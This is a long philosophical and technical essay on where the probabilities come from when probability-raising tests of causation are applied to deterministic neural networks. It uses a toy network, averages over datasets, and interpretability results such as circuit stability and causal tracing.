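# Where the probabilities come from when probability-raising tests of causation are applied to deterministic neural networks

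## What probability-raising theories need and why a forward pass does not supply it

Probabilistic theories of causation are philosophical theories that start from the idea that a cause makes its effect more probable. On such a theory, smoking causes lung cancer because smokers get the disease more often than non-smokers, even though many smokers never get it. Hans Reichenbach gave the first fully developed version in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), Christopher Hitchcock ranks these theories among the leading ones of the second half of the twentieth century, but says that causal modelling, a set of methods from statistics and computer science, has since largely replaced them.

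Researchers who study neural networks also make causal claims, for instance that a particular value inside a network made it give one answer rather than another. A network computes its output from its input by arithmetic, using weights, which are numbers fixed by training. Mathematically, running the same network on the same input always produces the same value at every step. That calculation contains no probabilities, so anyone who wants to know whether an internal value raised the probability of an answer has to get the probabilities from somewhere else.

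### Four versions of the test

Write P(E | C) for the probability of E given C. Its standard definition is a ratio, P(E and C) divided by P(C). On the plainest test, C causes E when

P(E | C) > P(E | not-C).

Suppes (1984), in *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality*, illustrates the idea with an old study of inoculation against cholera. Of 818 people, 749 escaped the disease, about 92%. Of the 279 who were inoculated, 276 escaped it (99%), as did 473 of the other 539 (88%). Suppes compares the 99% with the 92% for everyone, testing whether P(E | C) > P(E), where C is inoculation and E is escaping the disease. Other philosophers compare the 99% with the 88%. The two comparisons always agree on whether C raises the probability of E, provided that C and its absence both have nonzero probability, a condition that will fail in a deterministic network.

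Passing this test does not establish that C causes E. Probability-raising is symmetric, so if C raises the probability of E, then E also raises the probability of C, and the inequality does not show which is the cause. The inequality also holds between events that only share a cause. For example, a falling barometer raises the probability of a storm because low air pressure produces both.

Reichenbach and Suppes dealt with the barometer by looking at earlier events. An event B screens C off from E when P(E | B and C) = P(E | B), that is, when C makes no further difference to the probability of E once B is given. Air pressure screens the barometer off from the storm. On their definition, C causes E if C comes first, C raises the probability of E, and no event earlier than C or simultaneous with it screens C off from E. The definition excludes later events because they can screen off a genuine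 cause. Unprotected sex causes AIDS only through HIV infection, which screens the sex off from the disease. Because the infection comes after the sex, the sex still counts as a cause.

Suppes calls an earlier event that passes the plain test a *prima facie* cause. The cause is *spurious* if some earlier partition (a set of mutually exclusive events, one of which must occur) screens it off, and *genuine* if none does.

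Cartwright and Skyrms then noticed, at about the same time, that a common cause can hide a real effect as well as fake one. Suppose that country people smoke more than city people, and that city air is worse for the lungs than tobacco. Smokers might then get less lung cancer overall than non-smokers, even though smoking raises the risk in the country and also raises it in the city. Cartwright's remedy was to require

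P(E | C and B) > P(E | not-C and B) for every background context B.

A background context specifies whether each other cause of E is present or absent, leaving out those that C itself brings about. If we held fixed the tar in the lungs, for example, smoking would look harmless. Skyrms required only that C raise the probability of E in at least one context and lower it in none. Eells kept Cartwright's condition for a *positive* cause and added that a *negative* cause lowers the probability in every context, a *neutral* factor changes it in none, and a *mixed* cause is anything else. He also tied every such claim to a population, since a factor may be positive in one population and mixed in a larger one.

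John Dupré objected that Cartwright's requirement of unanimity across contexts is too strict, because a rare gene that made smoking protective would stop smoking from counting as a cause of cancer. He proposed averaging over contexts instead, weighting each by its frequency, which is roughly what a randomised trial measures. In Sober and Papineau's *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation*, Elliott Sober uses the same average to measure how strong a cause is. He takes differences rather than ratios, so a factor that raises a probability from 0.25 to 0.75 counts as a stronger cause than one that raises it from 0.001 to 0.003.

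Listing the background contexts requires already knowing what the other causes are, so the definition no longer explains causation in terms of probability alone. Suppes also objected that nobody can know when a situation is causally homogeneous, and he doubted that the notion was well defined.

The version that uses interventions comes from causal modelling, above all from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Conditioning on C means looking at the cases in which C happens to be present. Intervening means setting C from outside while everything downstream runs as usual. Pearl writes this do(C), and the test becomes

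P(E | do(C)) > P(E | do(not-C)).

Pushing the barometer needle down by hand does not bring on a storm, so the barometer is ruled out as a cause without any search for a screening event. The calculation is also simple, given a causal model with its probabilities. The model writes the joint probability of all the variables as a product, with one factor for the probability of each variable given its direct causes. To intervene on C, one deletes C's factor, sets C to the chosen value in the other factors, and leaves them otherwise unchanged.

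### General claims and single cases

"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim, while "Jill's heavy smoking caused her lung cancer" is about a single case and is false unless Jill smoked heavily and got lung cancer. The general claim has no such condition. As Sober points out in Sober and Papineau, smoking could be a cause of heart attacks even if nobody smoked.

Probability-raising fits general causal claims better than claims about what caused a particular event. In one of Hitchcock's examples, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy hits 50% of the time and Billy 90%. Both throw, and Suzy's rock smashes the bottle while Billy's misses. Billy's throw raised the probability of a smash from 50% to 95%, but it did not smash the bottle. A cause can also lower the probability of its effect. Suppose instead that Billy plans to throw only if Suzy doesn't, with a 10% chance either way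 that he departs from the plan. Suzy's throw lowers the probability of a smash from 81% to 54.5%, because it usually keeps the better thrower from throwing. If her rock then hits, her throw still caused the bottle to break.

The natural single-case version of the test applies Cartwright's inequality only in the actual background context. David Lewis's *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986) instead compares two chances, where a chance is an objective probability that belongs to one particular event. The first is the chance that the effect actually had just after the cause occurred, and the second is the chance it would have had at that time without the cause. If the second is smaller by a large factor, the effect depends on the cause. Lewis then let causation run along chains of such dependence, so Suzy's throw counts as a cause of the smash. Her throw raised the chance that her rock would be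 in flight, and by then Billy had already held back, so the rock in flight raised the chance of a smash.

Causal claims about a network can be general or about a single run. "This unit causes the network to answer yes" is a general claim and, following Eells, should specify the population of inputs it covers. "This unit's value caused the answer on this input" is about a single run.

### A forward pass, and a network small enough to check by hand

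A forward pass is one computation of a network's output from one input, with the weights held constant. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write it as a chain of layers. The input is layer zero, each later layer is a fixed function of the layer before it, and the last layer is the output. The whole network is therefore one function of the input. The values between the input and output are *hidden units*, the simplest kind of internal feature that someone might test as a cause. A *logit* is the raw score that the network gives to an output option.

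For a concrete case, take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and four hidden units:

- a = x1
- b = x2
- c = x1
- d = x1 times x2

The logit is z = 2a + 2b + 0c − d − 0.5, and the output Y is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Only four runs are possible.

| x1 | x2 | a | b | c | d | z | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
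| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |

Units a and b drive the output. Unit c copies x1, but its outgoing weight is zero, so it has no effect on the output. Unit d is weakly inhibitory. It subtracts 1 from the logit, which is never enough to flip Y, whatever the values of a and b. Because we can see how the network works, we can judge a test by its results. A good test should at least distinguish a from c.

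Conditioning and intervening are different operations on a network, just as they are on a barometer. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a chat model that refuses some requests. One can measure, over a set of prompts, whether refusals are more or less common than usual when an internal representation has a certain value. One can also overwrite that representation and measure how the refusal rate changes. Or one can take a single prompt on which the model wrongly complied and ask what internal change would have made it refuse. They warn that an answer to one of these questions does not justify an answer to the next, and they complain that researchers often describe correlations in terms that imply control.

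### With the input fixed, there is nothing to condition on

Suppose the input is (1,1) and ask whether a = 1 caused Y = 1. The plain test calls for P(Y = 1 | a = 0). But the input and the weights fix a at 1, so a = 0 has probability zero, and the ratio is

P(Y = 1 and a = 0) / P(a = 0) = 0/0.

It is undefined, and the same is true for b, c and d, which all equal 1 on this input. Adding a background context does not help, because conditioning on more facts cannot give probability to a case that had none.

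Philosophers identified this problem long before anyone applied the test to networks. Lewis considered a deterministic world, in which everything that happens has probability one, and concluded: "The requisite conditional probabilities will go undefined, and the theory will fall silent." He thought this disqualified any analysis of single cases by conditional probability. People who believe in determinism still say that the match caused the fire, and it would be odd if determinism made that claim false. Sober was less troubled by the problem, and in Sober and Papineau he lists intermediate probabilities among the assumptions the theory has to make.

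Suppes's form of the inequality, P(E | C) > P(E), can be evaluated here, but it fails. With the input at (1,1), P(Y = 1 | a = 1) and P(Y = 1) are both 1. Salmon notes in a footnote to *Probabilistic Causality* that if every case under consideration is a case of teeing off in golf, then teeing off cannot be even a prima facie cause of a birdie. One form of the plain test therefore yields no verdict and the other rejects every unit, so neither separates a from c.

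The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that some conditional probabilities are well defined even when the condition has probability zero and the ratio definition gives no value. A defender of conditioning might therefore blame the ratio definition, but even if Hájek is right in general, the network's equations don't determine the conditional probability needed here. On the input (1,0), for example, c = 1 and Y = 1, and the value of P(Y = 1 | c = 0) depends on why c is 0. If c is 0 because x1 was 0, then a is also 0, the logit is −0.5, and Y is 0, so the probability is 0. If c is 0 because somebody overwrote it and changed nothing else, Y is still 1, so the probability is 1. Anyone who extends the definition has to choose between these readings, and the second is an intervention on c.

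### With many inputs, the input screens everything off

The obvious repair is to let the input vary. Give each of the four inputs a probability of 1/4, and every unit is now sometimes 0 and sometimes 1. All the plain comparisons exist:

| Unit | P(Y = 1 given unit = 1) | P(Y = 1 given unit = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1/2 |
| b | 1 | 1/2 |
| c | 1 | 1/2 |
| d | 1 | 2/3 |

All four units pass, including c, whose weight is zero, and d, which pushes the logit the wrong way. These two pass for the same reason the barometer does, since c is 1 exactly when a is 1, and d is 1 only when both inputs are 1.

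Reichenbach and Suppes built the screening-off condition for just this situation, so apply it. The event x1 = 1 comes before c = 1, and P(Y = 1 | x1 = 1 and c = 1) equals P(Y = 1 | x1 = 1), since both are 1. So x1 screens c off from the output, and c is not a cause. Good. Unfortunately one can replace c with a in that calculation and not a number changes. Nor does it depend on this network or on equal probabilities. In any deterministic network the full input fixes the value of every hidden unit, and it fixes the output too. Once the input is given, learning a unit's value adds no information, so for any unit h and any input x on which h takes the value in question,

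P(Y | x and h) = P(Y | x).

The input always comes first. On the Reichenbach–Suppes definition, then, no hidden unit in any deterministic network is a cause of its output.

The input screens a off because the network is deterministic, not because the input comes first. If a copied x1 correctly only nine times in ten, then on the input (1,0) the output would be 1 with probability 0.9, but given a = 1 as well, it would be 1 for certain. Knowing a would then add information to knowing the input, so the input would no longer screen a off. Each step in a chain makes its own difference to the probabilities when the steps are chancy, but in a deterministic chain the first step determines all the others.

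For the partition version, Salmon notes that Suppes's definitions require the relevant probabilities to be nonzero. Taken strictly, this rules out the partition into four separate inputs, because a = 1 never occurs with (0,0). A coarser partition cannot screen off a either. Each of its members would have to be compatible with a = 1, so (0,0) would have to share a member with an input on which a is 1. Within that member the output is sometimes 0, but given a = 1 it is always 1. Under the strict definition, a is therefore a genuine cause, and by the same argument so are b, d and the useless c. Hitchcock treats Reichenbach's and Suppes's definitions as equivalent. The difference between them matters little when probabilities are intermediate, but in a deterministic network it determines whether every unit in the table is a cause or none is.

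Suppes worried that someone who has seen the data can always construct an event that renders a prima facie cause spurious, so he judged genuineness relative to a given stock of concepts. Leaving the input out of that stock, so that only the hidden units remain, does not distinguish the driver from its idle copy, because a and c are simultaneous and always equal. Reichenbach's condition covers simultaneous events, so each screens off the other and neither is a cause. If only earlier events can screen off, as in Suppes's wording, both are causes.

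Background contexts do not solve the problem either. To test a on Cartwright's definition, one holds fixed the other causes of Y that a does not itself produce, including x1. But x1 determines a, so one of the two values of a being compared is always impossible. If one leaves out the inputs and holds only b and d fixed, a must be 1 when both are 1, and 0 when b is 1 and d is 0. The combination b = 0, d = 1 never occurs. Only the context in which both are 0 allows a comparison, and there a raises the probability of Y = 1 from 0 to 1. So does c, but once a is also held fixed, no comparison is possible for c. Suppes doubted that anyone could find a causally homogeneous situation. Specifying a neural network's input produces one, but leaves no variation for a probability to describe.

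The formal results in causal modelling exclude this case. Pearl proves that probabilities and time order together determine a unique causal graph under certain conditions, one of which is that every possible combination of values has a positive probability. The network fails this condition because it produces only four of the sixteen combinations its four hidden units could take.

### With interventions on one input, probability drops out

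Interventions avoid the zero in the denominator. We set a to 0 and run the rest of the computation, and the result is well defined even if the network would never have produced that value. Interventions also finally distinguish a from c. With the four inputs equally likely, P(Y = 1 | do(c = 1)) and P(Y = 1 | do(c = 0)) are both 3/4, because c has no effect.

Lewis's comparison of chances has the same advantage by design. It depends on what would have happened without the cause, so it doesn't require dividing by the probability that the cause is absent. Lewis claimed that it works the same way in deterministic and chancy worlds. He also rules out reasoning backwards from the missing cause to a different past. Without that rule, "if c had been 0" would mean "if x1 had been 0", and the idle copy would again appear to be a cause.

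The network is still deterministic after an intervention. Given a fixed input x and a unit set to v, the output is either 1 or not, so P(Y = 1 | do(a = v)) is 1 or 0. The difference between two such probabilities can only be 1, 0 or −1, and it is 1 when the output is 1 with the feature and 0 without it. For a fixed input, "C raised the probability of E" therefore reduces to "E would not have happened without C", which is an ordinary counterfactual test.

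Northcott (2009), in *Natural-born determinists*, reaches the same equivalence in a different way. He proposes judging single cases by the chance of the effect at the time the effect occurs. That chance is trivially 0 or 1, so, as he observes, the criterion amounts to a simple counterfactual one. The proposal is substantive in an indeterministic world, because the chance just after the cause may be 0.5. In a forward pass, the chance is already 0 or 1 when the input goes in, so the proposal has no earlier, intermediate chance to replace. This assumes that a deterministic system cannot have real chances between 0 and 1, which is disputed.

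On the input (1,0), the counterfactual test correctly identifies unit a, but not c, as a cause of Y. Setting a to 0 lowers the logit from 1.5 to −0.5, which changes Y, while setting c to 0 changes nothing.

On (1,1) it does badly.

| Unit set to 0 | z (2.5 without intervention) | Y |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 1 |
| b | 0.5 | 1 |
| c | 2.5 | 1 |
| d | 3.5 | 1 |

No single change flips the output, so by this test none of the four units caused it, and a is back in the same class as c. Yet if anything has causes, this output does, since setting a and b to 0 together makes the logit −1.5. Either unit is enough without the other. Northcott says explicitly that he is not addressing cases of this kind. A more elaborate definition by Luke Fenton-Glynn lets the tester hold other variables at their actual values during the comparison. In the simplified form that Hitchcock gives, it does not count a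 as a cause either, because b's actual value is 1, which is enough to produce the output.

One could measure the logit instead of Y. On (1,1), units a and b each add 2 to the score, c adds nothing and d subtracts 1. These effects are informative, but each comes from comparing two exact numbers, and a higher score is not a higher probability without a rule for converting scores into probabilities.

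### Where randomness could enter

A probability strictly between 0 and 1 has to get into the calculation at one of four places.

- **Inputs.** Someone draws x1 and x2 from a dataset, or disturbs them with noise, and the network does its fixed arithmetic on whatever arrives.
- **Hidden values.** Someone overwrites a unit with a value drawn at random, switches units on and off at random, or assumes a distribution over the states that the units could be in.
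- **Weights.** The numbers 2, 2, 0 and −1 could themselves be uncertain, or could vary from one training run to the next.
- **Output.** The rule that Y is 1 whenever z is positive could give way to a random draw in which a higher logit makes Y = 1 more likely. Under that rule even d would make a difference on (1,1), since taking 1 off the logit would lower the probability of the output without having to flip it.

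## Probabilities from the inputs: averaging a unit's effect over a dataset

Most researchers who report the causal effect of a unit take their probabilities from a set of inputs. They fix the unit at some value, run the network on every input in a dataset, and count how often a given output appears. Joshi and colleagues write the quantity as

E over x of P(y | do(h), x),

where h is the internal feature, y is the output and x is an input drawn from a distribution p. In a deterministic network each term inside the average is 0 or 1, so the average is just the share of inputs on which the output is y after the intervention. The network supplies a list of zeros and ones, one per input, and p supplies the weights that turn the list into a probability.

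### Average effects of inputs, then of hidden units

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues gave an early version in *Neural Network Attributions* (2019). They treat a network as a structural causal model, a set of variables with an equation for each. The equations for the hidden and output units are the network's own arithmetic. All the randomness comes from exogenous variables, which are set outside the model and determine the inputs.

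For a feature with two values, the usual definition of the average causal effect is

E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)],

where E[y | ...] is the average output. Most network inputs, such as the brightness of a pixel, have many possible values, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead take the average output when an input is set to α and subtract a baseline. The baseline is the same quantity averaged over every value the input could be set to. Without other information, they treat all those values as equally likely. Two distributions are therefore involved. The other inputs vary as they do in the data, while the input under test varies as an imaginary experimenter would vary it.

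In the example network, x1 and x2 are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Setting x1 to 1 makes Y = 1 with probability 1, and setting it to 0 makes Y = 1 with probability 1/2. The baseline is 3/4, so x1 = 1 has an effect of +1/4 and x1 = 0 has an effect of −1/4. Under the two-valued definition, the effect of x1 is 1/2.

The obvious way to compute such an average is to hold one input at α, draw the others from the data, and average the outputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues considered this too slow, and too noisy when there are many inputs. They approximate the network near the mean input μ instead:

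E[y | do(x_i = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(HΣ).

Here f is the network as a function of its inputs, H is the matrix of its second derivatives at μ, Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs under the intervention, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula depends on the dataset only through its means and covariances.

The averaging is meant to stop the particular values of the other inputs from influencing an input's score. The paper gives the example of y = ab, for which an older method called integrated gradients gives a = 3 a score of about 3.5 when b is 5 and about 51 when b is 100. Averaging over the data gives a = 3 a single score, but for this function that score is (3 − the mean of a) times the mean of b, so it still depends on the values of b in the dataset.

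Integrated gradients is an average over inputs, as *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) explains. It averages the effect of a tiny increase in one input at every point on a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. In the example network, with baseline (0,0) and actual input (1,1), the method attributes 1.5 each to x1 and x2, which together make up the whole rise in the logit from −0.5 to 2.5. The distribution over inputs comes from the method, so points on the line such as (0.5, 0.5) need not occur in any dataset.

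Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested only inputs. They substituted the hidden units' equations into the output's equation, so the effects of a and c are combined into a single effect of x1. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) divides an input's average effect into a direct part and a part that runs through other inputs it influences, but this doesn't separate a from c either.

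For hidden units, researchers adapted causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through something in between. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, use a formulation that they credit to Pearl and to work on language models by Jesse Vig and colleagues in 2020. Run the network on a prompt x. Then run it on x again, but give the unit the value M(x′) that it would have had on an altered prompt x′. The unit's score for this pair of prompts is the change in the output measure:

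S(x, x′) = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x)).

Averaging S over many pairs gives the unit a score for the whole task. The choice of altered prompts, which determines the replacement values, is another source of probability.

### One network, five datasets

With independent, fair inputs, all four units of the example network pass the conditioning test, even the unread copy c and the inhibitor d. Average intervention effects work much better, giving 0.5 for a and b and 0 for c and d.

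The figure for a has a simple explanation. Setting a to 1 makes Y = 1 on every input. Setting a to 0 leaves Y = 1 only when x2 = 1. So

P(Y = 1 | do(a = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(a = 0)) = 1 − P(x2 = 1) = P(x2 = 0).

By the same reasoning, the effect of b is P(x1 = 0). The two units have identical weights, but each unit's effect depends on how often the other is inactive and so can't substitute for it. If x1 is 1 on 90% of inputs and x2 is 1 on 10%, the effect of a is 0.9 and the effect of b is 0.1.

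The table gives the effect of a in five datasets, each with x1 equal to 0 half the time. The last column shows how much P(Y = 1) falls, relative to the unmodified network, when a is set to 0 on every input.

| Dataset | Conditioning on a | Setting a to 1 rather than 0 | Removing a |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 fair and independent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| x2 always 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 always 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
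| x2 = 1 − x1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x2 = x1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

When x2 is always 1, a is not a cause on any of the three measures. When x2 = 1 − x1, the output is always 1, so conditioning on a shows no difference in the output, even though removing a would change half the outputs to 0.

In the last row, conditioning gives a the highest possible score. It gives d the same score, because d also equals x1 on both of the inputs that occur. Removing a has no effect, because b replaces it. The 0.5 in the middle column comes entirely from the input (0,0) with a forced to 1, a combination that the network never produces by itself. So even researchers who agree to intervene and use the same dataset can disagree about whether a has any effect.

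A similar choice arises in real language models. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) reports that ablating an attention head, a component that carries information between positions in a text, lowered the probability of an associated word more on prompts where the head had been active. An average over all prompts includes many on which there was little to remove. In the first row of the table, removing a lowers P(Y = 1) by 0.25 over all inputs, but by 0.5 over the inputs on which a was 1.

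### From the average back to one prompt

The average effect of a is 0.5 because its effect is 1 on two inputs and 0 on the other two. Someone who knows only the average cannot tell what effect a had on (1,1).

An average effect of zero can also mislead, because a unit's effects on different inputs can cancel out. Suppose a different network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 (the exclusive-or function). Changing x1 always changes the output, but raising x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output when x2 = 0 and lowers it when x2 = 1. With fair, independent inputs, the average effect is therefore 0.

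Joshi and colleagues are concerned with this gap. A typical activation-patching experiment shows that overwriting a set of components changes the output distribution on average over the prompts tested. Researchers then often describe those components as the mechanism for the behaviour, which implies that the output on a specific prompt would have been different without them. The average doesn't establish this, because other components may be able to produce the same output, as b can in the example network.

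Joshi and colleagues treat the claim about one prompt as a counterfactual, which they consider harder to support than a claim about an intervention. In one of their examples, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they ask what it would have output if its fifth layer had held the values it has for "The Colosseum is in". Following Pearl, they first infer the unobserved factors that produced the original run, then change the fifth layer, and then recompute the output with those factors held fixed.

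In medicine, most of the difficulty lies in the first step, because researchers cannot rerun a patient's case with the same unobserved factors. A forward pass has no unobserved factors to infer, so Méloux and colleagues say that a component's effect can be computed exactly for one input and one specified alteration. Joshi and colleagues are right that the average effect over a dataset doesn't answer the question about a single prompt, but for a deterministic network, running that prompt again with the component altered usually will.

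Rerunning the network does not determine which other units to hold fixed. On (1,1), whether a counts as a cause depends on whether b keeps its value, so Joshi and colleagues' demand that researchers specify what stays fixed still applies.

They also tried to measure how often researchers overreach. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. A recurring pattern was generalising from a single distribution of prompts. The estimate is rough because a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main annotation, the papers were not a random sample, and many of the verbs in question (such as "encodes") are ambiguous. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction.

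### Eells and Dupré on the same network

Averaging over inputs is close to what Dupré proposed. As Hitchcock sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dupré counts C as a cause of E when

Σ P(E | C and B) × P(B) > Σ P(E | not-C and B) × P(B),

where the sums run over the background contexts B. With complete inputs as the contexts, one side of this comparison is always undefined, as it was for Cartwright's test. Replacing C with do(C) fixes that, and each side is then the average over inputs that Joshi and colleagues write down. Dupré wanted the comparison made in a "fair sample", one representative of the whole population.

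Eells instead considers each context separately. For unit a, the only context that matters is the value of x2. Where x2 = 0, setting a to 1 rather than 0 raises the probability of Y = 1 from 0 to 1, and where x2 = 1 it makes no difference. On Eells's definitions, a is a positive cause in a population where x2 is always 0, neutral in one where x2 is always 1, and mixed in one that contains both, even though it never lowers the probability. Dupré would count a as a cause in any population that includes a case where x2 = 0.

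Changing the dataset also affects the two approaches differently. In the exclusive-or network, the average effect of x1 is P(x2 = 0) − P(x2 = 1). If x2 is usually 0, x1 is a cause of the output by Dupré's test. Adding enough inputs with x2 = 1 makes x1 a preventer, even though the network hasn't changed. By Eells's test, x1's effect is "mixed" as long as the dataset includes inputs with both values of x2.

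That stability has a drawback. A large collection of text contains so many contexts that almost any unit in a language model probably raises the probability of a given word in some but not in others. If nearly every unit is mixed, the classification isn't much use until someone divides the prompts into narrower populations.

Hitchcock regards the dispute between Eells and Dupré as one about how to use the word "cause", since they agree about which factors are causally relevant. This seems right for networks, where both could accept the same effect for each input and differ only over how to summarise the effects. But researchers do publish summaries, and readers can't interpret an average without knowing which inputs it covers.

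### Findings that change with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated unit 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. The top sentences among 164,246 questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described dated historical events, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

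To see whether this was typical, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four collections of text. The sets were the top sentences for 25 randomly chosen units and 33 random directions (arbitrary weighted combinations of units), plus 29 random sets for comparison. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the units, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets. But the patterns depended on the collection, and each unit showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four.

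Part of Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation is that each collection occupies its own region of the model's internal space, so the highest-scoring sentences in one region need not resemble those in another. The annotators knew which collection they were reading, which may have influenced the patterns they reported, but this can't explain why they so seldom found patterns in random sets.

This experiment measured activations but not their effects on the output, so it is more relevant to conditioning than to intervention. It shows how easily a researcher could misdescribe a cause. If unit 221 did affect some output, a researcher using Quora data would report that song questions were responsible, while one using Wikipedia data would report historical dates.

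*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* partly answers this objection by using varied text. Its prompts came from the Pile, a large collection built from many smaller ones, and each set of prompts drew on at least two of those. The paper argues that a pattern is more meaningful when it holds across such varied text, but acknowledges that a unit could still be most active in only one kind of context. The mixture is also still a particular distribution, with proportions that its compilers chose.

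Méloux and colleagues studied causal effects directly in circuits, the subsets of a network's connections that researchers identify as responsible for a task. Their three tasks were completing a sentence with the right person's name, matching a verb to a singular or plural noun, and naming a year later than the one in the prompt. The models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, all small by current standards.

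For two of the tasks, they first calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small separately for each input. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about half the mean. When they estimated the effects with a common fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that a component's causal effect is a random variable and not a fixed property. This is accurate if the randomness is understood to come only from the choice of prompts, since the exact effect is fixed for a given pair of original and altered prompts. The example network has no noise, yet with fair inputs the effect of a has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Relative to the mean, that spread is twice what they report.

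Next they tested how much the circuits themselves changed. They created 100 versions of each dataset by bootstrap resampling (drawing prompts at random from the original, with repeats allowed) and used each version to look for a circuit. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They did the same with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts. The averages over all models and tasks were as follows.

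| Change to the data | Mean overlap between circuits | Inputs on which circuit and full model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. The average overlap here is well below 0.8, and the Llama models did worse than GPT-2 small.

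Resampling one dataset disturbed the circuits more than generating new ones did. A bootstrap resample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others, so it behaves like a smaller dataset, and Méloux and colleagues attribute much of the instability to limited samples. Selecting units by a cutoff makes the instability worse. Suppose the true effect of unit a is 0.5, and someone estimates it from ten random inputs and keeps units that score at least 0.4. About one sample in six gives 0.3 or less, and a then drops out of the circuit.

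More data would reduce this kind of error, but the effect of a would still differ between a dataset where x2 is usually 1 and one where it is usually 0. Changing the settings of the analysis on fixed data also sometimes produced almost entirely different circuits, so the data doesn't account for all the variation.

Even complete data may not identify a single circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions such as exclusive-or, which has only four possible inputs, and checked every candidate circuit. Many different circuits reproduced the full network's behaviour perfectly. Narrow datasets make the problem worse. If x2 always equals x1 in the example network, unit a alone reproduces every output and so does unit b alone, so two circuits with no unit in common both fit the data. Testing (1,0) and (0,1)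 as well would rule out both.

### Which dataset should count?

The training data is an obvious dataset to average over, because training adjusted the weights to reduce errors on those inputs. A unit's average effect over that data may help explain why the network came to have the unit. But someone who wants to know what the unit does now may care about inputs that were rare in training or absent from it.

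For safety, the inputs that matter are those the system will receive in use. Suppose an engineer tests the example network on a dataset in which x2 is always 1, finds that a has no effect, and deletes it. If a user then supplies (1,0), the network outputs 0 instead of 1. But nobody knows the deployment distribution in advance, and it changes as people find new uses for the system.

Most circuit studies use prompts written or generated for one task, usually in matched pairs that differ in a single respect. This makes effects easier to measure and is reasonable if the claim is about that task. However, the design of the prompt set then determines how often each kind of prompt appears, and these frequencies needn't match those in training or in use.

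None of the three seems to be the right choice in general, because each suits a different question. Eells's practice of naming the population is sensible here and takes only one sentence.

It would be more useful to know when a finding carries over from one population to another. Joshi and colleagues note that causal inference researchers study this problem under the name transportability, and say that interpretability researchers have largely not taken it up. In the example network, the effect of a is 1 when x2 = 0 and 0 when x2 = 1, so its average effect in a new dataset equals the frequency of x2 = 0. This calculation requires a measured effect for every context in the new dataset. Two binary inputs give only four cases to check, but nobody can list all the contexts in which people will use a language model.

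## Probabilities from noise added to the input: causal tracing

Causal tracing adds random noise to part of a single prompt, so it can test a hidden value without first averaging over a dataset. The noise makes the right answer less probable. The experimenter then restores one hidden value to its value without the noise and measures how much of the lost probability returns. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a language model retrieves facts.

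### Three runs of one prompt

The main model was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion weights. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. Each layer then updates the list at every token position. The updated lists are called hidden states, and they correspond to units a to d in the example network.

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL should complete with "Seattle".

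1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the experimenter saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds a random number to each entry in the embeddings of the subject, the Space Needle. The numbers come from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero, with three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays in place, but the experimenter overwrites one hidden state with its value from the clean run. Everything downstream then runs as usual.

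Write o for the right token, ε for the noise and h for the restored state. With averages taken over ε,

total effect = P(o) − E[P(o | ε)]

indirect effect of h = E[P(o | ε, do(h = clean value))] − E[P(o | ε)].

Meng and colleagues drew the noise ten times for each of 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly. The noise cut the mean probability of the correct token from 27.0% to about 8.5%, an average total effect they report as 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the hidden state at layer 15 for the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss.

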